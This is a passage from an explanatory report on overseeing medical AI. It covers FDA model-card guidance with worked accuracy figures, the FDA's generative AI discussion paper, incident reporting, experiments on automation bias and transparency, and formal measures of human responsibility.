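| Description | Users, intended use, patients and setting, instructions, benefits, place in the clinical workflow, inputs and outputs, degree of automation | Emergency doctors use it on adults' chest X-rays. It moves suspicious images up the queue, and a doctor reads every image. |
| Performance and limitations | Accuracy with margins of error, biases and failures, reproducibility, gaps in the data, unsuitable inputs, evidence, test data | 4,000 X-rays from four hospitals, 400 of them showing pneumonia. Sensitivity 90% (87–93%), specificity 85% (84–86%). Only 200 images came from portable machines. |
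| Risk management | Risks, computing needs, local testing, monitoring, reporting of failures, updates, security | A missed case may wait longer for a doctor. Each hospital tests the program for a month before relying on it. |
| Development | Sources, types, size, quality and diversity of the training data | 60,000 X-rays from two other hospitals, labelled by radiologists |

A doctor who sees only "90 per cent sensitivity" could easily trust PneumoFlag too much. In the test it correctly marked 360 of the 400 X-rays with pneumonia, but it also marked 540 of the 3,600 without it, so only 40 per cent of the X-rays it marked showed pneumonia. That is acceptable for a program that reorders a queue, but it would be a poor basis for prescribing antibiotics.

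The number of portable X-rays matters most to an intensive care unit, where patients are often too ill to go to the X-ray department. If pneumonia was as common in the 200 portable X-rays as in the other images, only about 20 of them showed it. A hospital could learn from this line that it should run its own test before using the program in intensive care.

### The FDA's own example

The FDA also wrote a complete public summary for an invented program that screens heart recordings for "Disease X". In the example, the makers tested the program on 25,000 patients from five health systems, and a fifth of the patients had the disease. The program found 84 per cent of the patients with the disease and cleared 83 per cent of those without it. The summary also gives the result as counts for 1,000 patients: the program would find 168 of the 200 with the disease and wrongly flag 136 of the other 800.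 These counts are much easier to use than a pair of percentages, and makers could easily include them in their own summaries.

The example also shows how a detailed summary can mislead. Its comparison table gives the new program a sensitivity of 87 per cent and an older device 82 per cent, and the FDA concludes that the new program performs better. But the 87 per cent comes from patients in the same two hospital networks that supplied the training data. In the larger, separate test, the program's sensitivity was 84 per cent, only two points above the older device's. The older device's margin of error extends to 85 per cent, so that difference could be due to chance. A reader can work this out only because the summary gives both figures and their sources.

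Results for small groups need the same care. The summary in the FDA's invented example gives a sensitivity of 83.6 per cent for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who make up 0.3 per cent of the sample, or 75 people. If a fifth of them had the disease, that figure would rest on about 15 cases, and its margin of error would run from roughly 60 to 95 per cent. The FDA left the margins blank in the example but tells makers to supply them. Its completed card warns that only a tenth of the participants (2,500 people) were under 40, but does not mention how few were Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients.

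### Cases that the software rejects

Rejecting difficult cases can also make a device look better. In the draft's example, two phone apps, A and B, diagnose skin disease with the same model, but A rejects more photographs as too poor to use. If some of those photographs are usable but hard to diagnose, A will appear more accurate than B. The FDA therefore recommends that makers report how many cases the software rejects and recalculate its accuracy with every rejected case counted as wrong.

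LumineticsCore rejects some photographs too, leaving about 40 people without a result for every 1,000 it can assess. If 20 per cent of those 40 have retinopathy, counting those 8 people as missed lowers the sensitivity from about 87 to 84 per cent, slightly below the trial's goal. This way of counting is harsh, because a clinic that follows the instructions will send those patients to a specialist, but it shows why a buyer needs to know both the sensitivity and how many people get no result.

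### Two makers' disclosures compared

The published trial of LumineticsCore would provide most of the information needed for the performance section of a model card. It would be less useful for the risk management section, because a trial completed in 2017 cannot show how the device performs in clinics now.

Doctronic's public figures on prescription renewals would leave larger gaps in a model card, because they include no error rate measured against an independent standard. The card would also describe the test data behind the company's 99.2 per cent match with clinicians, so readers would see that the figure did not come from renewals. But Doctronic does not regard its software as a medical device, so in its view the FDA's rules on summaries do not apply.

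### Still a draft in late 2026

The FDA issued the guidance as a draft on 7 January 2025 and, as far as public reports show, had not finalised it by early December 2026. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put it on its second-tier "B-list" of documents to finish. It is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Even the final version will not bind makers, though companies that want quick authorisation have a reason to supply what reviewers ask for.

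The FDA also plans to draft advice on generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. In June the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any device that uses it. In March the agency had given "breakthrough designation", a status that does not itself permit sale, to a generative AI application for patients made by RecovryAI.

### What the FDA asks about generative AI

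On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a web page about the paper, the agency stresses that the paper is neither draft guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

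Testers cannot cover everything a chatbot might be asked or might answer. Researchers can test LumineticsCore on a representative sample of retinal photographs, but the range of inputs and outputs for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to a passage quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

The FDA's questions cover five subjects, which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, sets out:

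- **Risk.** The FDA would place each function on two scales. One runs from giving information, through recommending an action and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting with full autonomy. The other measures how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.
- **Testing before sale.** The agency is considering an approach loosely based on how doctors qualify. A device would first take standard tests of knowledge and safety. Makers would then check it in more realistic conditions, for example on past patients' data, with actors playing patients, or in a "shadow" trial where its answers do not affect care.
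- **Monitoring after sale.** Makers might repeat the tests periodically and have clinicians review samples of the output.
- **Underlying models.** Many devices will rely on a general-purpose "foundation model" from another company. The FDA asks how their makers can detect and respond to changes in it.
- **Agents.** Some systems can plan and carry out several steps by themselves, and the FDA asks whether they need extra oversight.

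A product could move along the first scale without a change to its code, as Doctronic's software would once doctors stopped approving each renewal. However, the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not explain which functions count as medical devices. The FDA's paper also does not specify how much evidence each combination of autonomy and harm would require.

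The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could bring useful devices to patients sooner, and some faults appear only in everyday use. But early patients would bear more of the risk, and the trade-off works only if someone finds the errors. Lenz writes that the FDA has allowed for such a trade-off in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also thinks the agency should first have addressed how makers should set the standard for a device with such varied output.

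The comment period closed on 19 October, and the public sent more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Healthcare providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya (2026), *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Digital Diagnostics already accepts much of that responsibility by contract. Formal rules may not come soon. Covington notes that the key guidance took years to appear after a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019.

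### Trade secrets

Makers spend heavily on collecting and labelling data, and a rival could save money by learning how they did it. In its draft, the FDA accepts this and tells makers to leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the public summary.

That exception answers the objection for most of the model card, because nobody could copy PneumoFlag from its sensitivity, its number of portable X-rays or its use of a convolutional neural network. The names of the hospitals that sold the training data are a more plausible secret, but a maker could withhold the names and still describe the patients. The exception's weakness is that the maker writes the summary and so is the first to decide what is secret.

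Disclosure is harder when a device is built on a foundation model, because the device's maker may not know the model's confidential details. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that the underlying model may affect safety-critical behaviour, such as which requests a device refuses. The FDA suggests a voluntary "master file". The model's developer would send confidential information directly to the agency, and device makers could, with permission, refer to the file in their own applications.

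A master file would let the regulator examine a model without exposing it to competitors. It might not help the device maker, who must still evaluate the finished product, or a hospital trying to find out why the product's advice had changed. Both would need at least a notice of each change to the model, which the developer could give without revealing how the model works.

### Will clinicians read it?

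An emergency doctor with a queue of patients is unlikely to open a PDF on the FDA's website. The regulators partly accept this. The FDA recommends digital cards with expandable sections, and the joint principles favour warnings at the moment of use. If PneumoFlag detected that an image came from a portable machine, a one-line warning on the screen would help the doctor more than a paragraph in the manual.

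Even if most doctors would not read a device's disclosures, other people can use them. A hospital's purchasing committee has more time than its doctors, and one careful reader there can protect thousands of patients by refusing a device or restricting its use. Researchers and journalists can compare products. They all need the maker to include the information.

The FDA cites research showing that model cards can increase users' trust and understanding. Greater understanding is plainly good, but greater trust helps only if the device deserves it. The agency also admits that for a complex neural network, even comprehensive information may not let users understand the basis of a recommendation or easily verify it. A doctor who has read the whole card knows that PneumoFlag misses one case in ten, but not whether the X-ray in front of her is that case. (The next section covers how often people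 catch such errors.)

### Why incident reports seldom identify the cause

Once a device is on sale, its maker must tell the FDA when the device "has or may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. Because of the words "may have", the maker must report even if no one has established the cause. The duty applies to all classes of device, whether or not they use AI. Makers must also report certain corrections and removals.

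Suppose PneumoFlag fails to mark an X-ray, a doctor reads the image two hours late, and the patient dies of pneumonia. Somebody must notice that the program missed the case before the FDA can get a useful report. The doctor may remember only that the night was busy. Even if the hospital links the death to the program, the patient may have been too ill for the delay to matter, or the doctor may have read the image late for some other reason.

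The report also cannot show whether the program was faulty. PneumoFlag misses 10 per cent of cases when it works as tested, so one missed case is no evidence that anything has gone wrong. To detect a decline, investigators would need to know how many people with pneumonia the program had assessed. A hundred reported misses among 500 such patients would be alarming, since about 50 would be expected. If there were 10,000 such patients, a hundred would be far fewer than expected, most likely because hospitals had failed to report most of the misses.

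Better records would settle some of these questions. If the hospital kept the X-ray, the program's output, the software version and the time the doctor saw the result, an expert could establish what the program did and whether it affected the doctor's decision. Because each new version must have its own identifier, investigators can check whether errors began with an update.

Detecting a general decline in performance takes regular measurement instead of scattered reports. In the FDA's Disease X example, the software calculates its own performance every six months and emails the hospital and the maker if the result is out of range. Participating hospitals can also read anonymised reports of successes and failures elsewhere. The FDA does not explain in the example where the correct answers needed to calculate performance would come from. As with LumineticsCore, a hospital would have to examine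 a sample of the patients who tested negative.

American officials have recognised the gap in monitoring. In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has since told the agency to assess whether it needs new legal powers to oversee the devices after they are sold.

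## Experiments on whether a supervisor can catch the machine's errors

A doctor who uses PneumoFlag has to catch the program's misses herself. Uber gave its safety driver in Tempe a similar task, as did the US Army with its Patriot crews and Utah with the doctors who review AI prescription renewals. Researchers have tested whether people can do this, usually by giving them advice that includes known errors and counting how often they notice. People often miss the errors, though how often depends on their expertise and on how they receive the advice.

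### Radiologists and false findings

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in blood vessels. Each reader saw every scan twice, once with an AI program's marks and once without. On ten of the scans the program had marked something harmless, such as a normal widening where one vessel branches off another.

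Without the program, the least experienced readers called these ten scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. When they saw the program's false marks, they did so in only 7. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and the most experienced stayed at 19. The last result is encouraging, but it comes from only three readers. The scans were also hard, since readers working without the program had some suspicion in more than a third of the readings.

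Chatbots may make automation bias worse, because fluent text can sound more certain than the evidence justifies. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging, trainee radiologists received some wrong interpretations from a language model. The researchers recorded automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the model's mistake, so their count may include trainees who would have made the same mistake unaided. The aneurysm researchers avoided this problem by having each reader also work alone.

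*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons trainees gave for changing their ratings of mammograms, or their confidence in those ratings, after seeing an AI program's output. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say they had noticed something they had missed as to say they trusted the program more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the program. A radiologist may therefore sign a report with more confidence without having looked at the image again.

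*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the review's clearest estimate of automation bias. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists thought was from an AI system, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

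| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Average number of the 12 wrong suggestions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 |

The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the experiment. The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, but they corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions.

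These percentages probably overstate the harm from wrong advice. They compare how radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions, but don't show how the same radiologists would have done alone, so part of the gap may be the benefit of right advice. The suggestions were also wrong in 30 per cent of the 40 test cases, a rate far too high for a real product. A better product would mislead radiologists less often, but they might also check its suggestions less carefully.

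General warnings may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. This is evidence against the idea that a doctor who knows a program's error rate will catch its errors.

Dratsch suggests showing radiologists the system's confidence in each result, teaching them how it reaches its results, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The last suggestion uses the accountability principle as a safety measure. Feeling accountable may well make a radiologist look longer at an image, but it cannot provide the skill to recognise a mistake, which the least experienced radiologists needed most.

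### Operators who see the machine's reasons

Military researchers have had more success with explanations. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent. The agent recommended a best plan and a second choice for each mission. In three of the eight missions, its advice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence.

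Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency and received wrong advice nine times in the 24 missions. Participants performed better at higher levels of transparency, without taking longer to respond or having more work to do.

Later results were less consistent. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five such studies, including Mercado's, for Australia's defence research agency. Information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding still more made it worse in experiments by Wright and colleagues. Another team found that operators understood their situation better when they saw the agent's reasons and predictions, but not when they also saw its uncertainty. In Mercado's experiment, by contrast, trust rose only when participants saw the uncertainty.

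In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) synthesize research from medicine, defence and other fields but add no new experiment. They warn that detailed explanations can overload people and so encourage automation bias. They also warn that supervising a network of AI agents adds to the load, because one agent's error can become another's input.

### A clear model that hid its mistakes

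In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether transparency helps people catch errors. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple statistical model. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two features of the flat (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference between the groups had to come from the presentation.

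Each participant practised on ten flats and then estimated the prices of twelve more, the last two of which were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. A participant who noticed this should have estimated a price well below the model's.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula understood the model well enough to guess its predictions more accurately than the other participants. But on the three-bathroom flat, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

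Participants without a model did worse on ordinary flats than those who had one. They did better on the other odd flat, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, because no inflated prediction pulled their estimates up. Participants with a model did worse on ordinary flats than the model did alone, so they were changing its predictions when they should have left them alone. When the model was badly wrong, they changed its predictions too little.

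Judging by the last two experiments, the formula probably took up attention that people needed to notice the bathrooms. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note to some participants' screens saying that a flat was unusual. Without the note, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model, but with it the difference essentially disappeared.

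### Why explanations helped in one task and not the other

Mercado's participants had information that the agent lacked. If a commander wanted to avoid a certain road and the agent explained that it had chosen a plan for its speed, the operator could see that the agent had left out the commander's preference. The flat-buyers' formula was accurate, but it did not draw attention to the missing bedrooms. An explanation is more likely to help if the supervisor can compare it with something she knows independently and it leaves her enough attention to do so.

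This account fits the results, but nobody tested it by comparing the two tasks directly. The tasks also differed in other ways, since the operators chose between plans and the flat-buyers estimated a number.

If it is right, the supervisor of the twelve linen carts would gain little from seeing all their route calculations. A message such as "taking the inside corner to save time, person ahead" would help her more, if it came early enough for her to press the button. The talking shuttle in the IEEE 7001 example has a similar limitation, because it gives its reasons after the manoeuvre.

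Asking people to judge first could work for a radiologist, who could record her own rating before seeing the program's, though this would take up much of the time the program was supposed to save. It would not work for a Patriot crew with a minute to decide. Pointing out unusual cases is quicker, but somebody has to recognise them first. The researchers knew which flats were odd because they had chosen them. Uber's software did not identify its handling of Elaine Herzberg as unusual.

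A hospital could test its own staff by inserting known errors into the machine output they review, as Dratsch and colleagues did. If the staff catch only a fifth of the errors, the hospital should not count their signatures as a safeguard.

### Who people blame when driver and car both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated the blame and causal responsibility of the human and of the car or its maker from 0 to 100.

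When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. But when the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine. The table gives the ratings for the machine's side in these crashes.

| Main driver | Second driver | First study (786 people) | Second study (382 people) |
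|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | None | | 75.6 |
| Machine | Machine | 68.0 | |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| Human | Machine | 53.4 | 48.5 |

Participants rated a machine that drove straight at a pedestrian as less blameworthy if a human was supposed to be watching it, even though the machine did the same thing in both cases. This suggests that Elish's "moral crumple zone" reflects a general tendency to blame a machine less when a human can share the blame.

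The second study repeated the main result of the first with new participants. In three further studies the human still got more blame, but the gap varied widely. It was 3.6 points when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, 10.7 points in another study, and 2.6 points in the last, which had 2,000 participants.

Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient on faulty cars, and suggest that national safety rules may work better than leaving standards to the courts. Their concern is reasonable, but the experiment's participants only read a short story, whereas jurors hear weeks of evidence. The Benavides jury put most of the fault on the driver, as the experiment might suggest, but still punished Tesla heavily.

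### Measuring a human's share of the outcome

Engineers have tried to put a number on how much a supervisor contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define human responsibility as the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's part is known:

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the final action and *Y* is the machine's recommendation or, in the general formula, everything the machine senses, calculates and selects. *H* is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The entropy of an action whose possible values have probabilities *p* is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty about the action once the recommendation is known. A score of 0 means that the machine's part fully determines the action, and a score of 1 means that it has no bearing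 on the action.

Suppose a program advises a doctor to renew or refuse each prescription, and she ends up renewing half of them. Before anyone sees the advice, the uncertainty about her decision is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. If she departs from the advice 2 per cent of the time, whichever way it goes, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14

Dividing by one bit gives her a score of 0.14. If she departs from the machine's output 20 per cent of the time, her score is 0.72.

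| How often she departs from the advice | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 2% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The last two rows show a weakness in the measure. A doctor who ignores the advice and tosses a coin gets the maximum score, while one who always does the opposite of what the program recommends gets zero, because anyone who knows the advice can predict her decision. The score measures how unpredictable the human is, which matches her influence only if she departs from the advice for good reasons.

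It also doesn't account for how much each decision matters. A supervisor who overrules the machine once in 1,000 decisions scores about 0.01, even if that one decision saves a life. Nor does it distinguish inattention from lack of control, since a safety driver who never looks up and a supervisor with a broken stop button both score 0. Comparing each with an ideal supervisor in the same position would help, because an attentive driver with working brakes would score more than 0, while nobody with a broken stop button could.

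Douer and Meyer say they measure causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual contribution to outcomes, and not blame or legal liability. Their score is an average over many future decisions, whereas Audita's degree of responsibility applies to one past accident. Douer and Meyer also assume that the system's behavior is stable over time, and they leave out how long the human has to decide. Their formula does not divide the machine's share among the people who designed, bought and deployed it.

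They apply the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or not, with an operator who makes the final decision. They assume the operator is perfectly rational and knows how good the machine is. If the machine is twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's score falls below 0.2, and at three times as good it is close to 0, because a rational operator defers to the more accurate machine. If the operator and the designers disagree strongly about how bad a mistake would be, the operator has reason to overrule the machine, and the score can rise to between 0.4 and 0.5 even with the much better machine.

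The calculation supports their main criticism of policies that only require a human to be involved. An operator with the final say may have almost no effect on what the weapon does. By their measure, it also makes no difference whether she must approve each attack or can only cancel it, because she has the same information either way. In practice, the two would differ if she had only seconds to cancel.

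### An argument that full accountability can be impossible

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further and argue that for some groups of people and AI agents, no way of dividing up responsibility can be fair and complete. They set four conditions:

- **Attributability.** Only those who had a causal effect on an outcome can be responsible for it.
- **Foreseeability.** Nobody's share of responsibility can exceed the probability that they could have given the outcome when they acted.
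- **Non-vacuity.** At least one participant must have a share above some minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 1.

The argument also depends on three assumptions about the system. Each machine's behaviour must be a mixture of what a human would have chosen and what the machine chooses by itself. Participants must have some ability to foresee an outcome if and only if they have some effect on it. If participants react to each other in a loop, their reactions must settle into a single stable result.

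The problem arises only in a loop that includes at least one human and one machine. Tibebu and Shemtaga give each machine an autonomy score between 0 and 1 by multiplying the fraction of its actions that its supervisor would not approve by the fraction of its beliefs that she could not work out from her own. They argue that if the least autonomous machine scores *a*, nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*. The shares of responsibility held by *n* participants can then add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). This is less than 1 whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, so some responsibility must go unassigned.

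The theorem applies to one person supervising one machine only if the machine reacts to her. When a radiologist reviews a program's finding and the program does not respond, there is no loop, however autonomous the program is. Most of the experiments above were of this kind. If a linen cart changed its route each time its supervisor stopped it, and she changed how she watched it, the two would form a loop with a threshold of 0.5. If 80 per cent of the cart's actions fell outside what she would approve and she could not work out 75 per cent of its beliefs, it would score 0.6, above the threshold. She and the cart could then have at most 0.4 each, leaving at least 0.2 with nobody.

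The sum includes a share for the cart. If only humans can be held accountable, as the accountability principle requires, only the supervisor's share of 0.4 counts. In a loop with one human, the four conditions therefore conflict with human-only accountability as soon as the machine has any autonomy, even well below the threshold.

That is a reason to doubt the conditions. Under the foreseeability condition, a maker who knowingly took a 1 per cent risk of killing someone would bear at most 1 per cent of the responsibility. Like Matthias's demand for control over the specific act, this condition makes it too hard to blame people who knowingly take risks.

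The limit on foresight is also doubtful, because people can foresee some outcomes without being able to predict a machine's moves. If a cart with no brakes runs in a crowded corridor all night, anyone can predict a collision without knowing which way the cart will turn.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their result on 3,000 randomly generated systems. The test confirms that their calculations are consistent, but not that real organisations behave this way. In their medical example, a physician works in a loop with two AI programs, and the less autonomous program has an autonomy score of 0.175, far below the threshold of about 0.67. They say audits and explanations cannot solve the problem while autonomy stays fixed, but by their definition, an explanation that helps a supervisor work out what the machine believes lowers its autonomy. Good explanations could therefore bring a system back under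 the threshold.

The model also leaves out the people with the most control, because it assumes that no one outside the loop has any causal effect on the outcomes that cause the trouble. Those people include the company that rewarded the cart for saving time and the manager who gave one supervisor twelve carts to watch.
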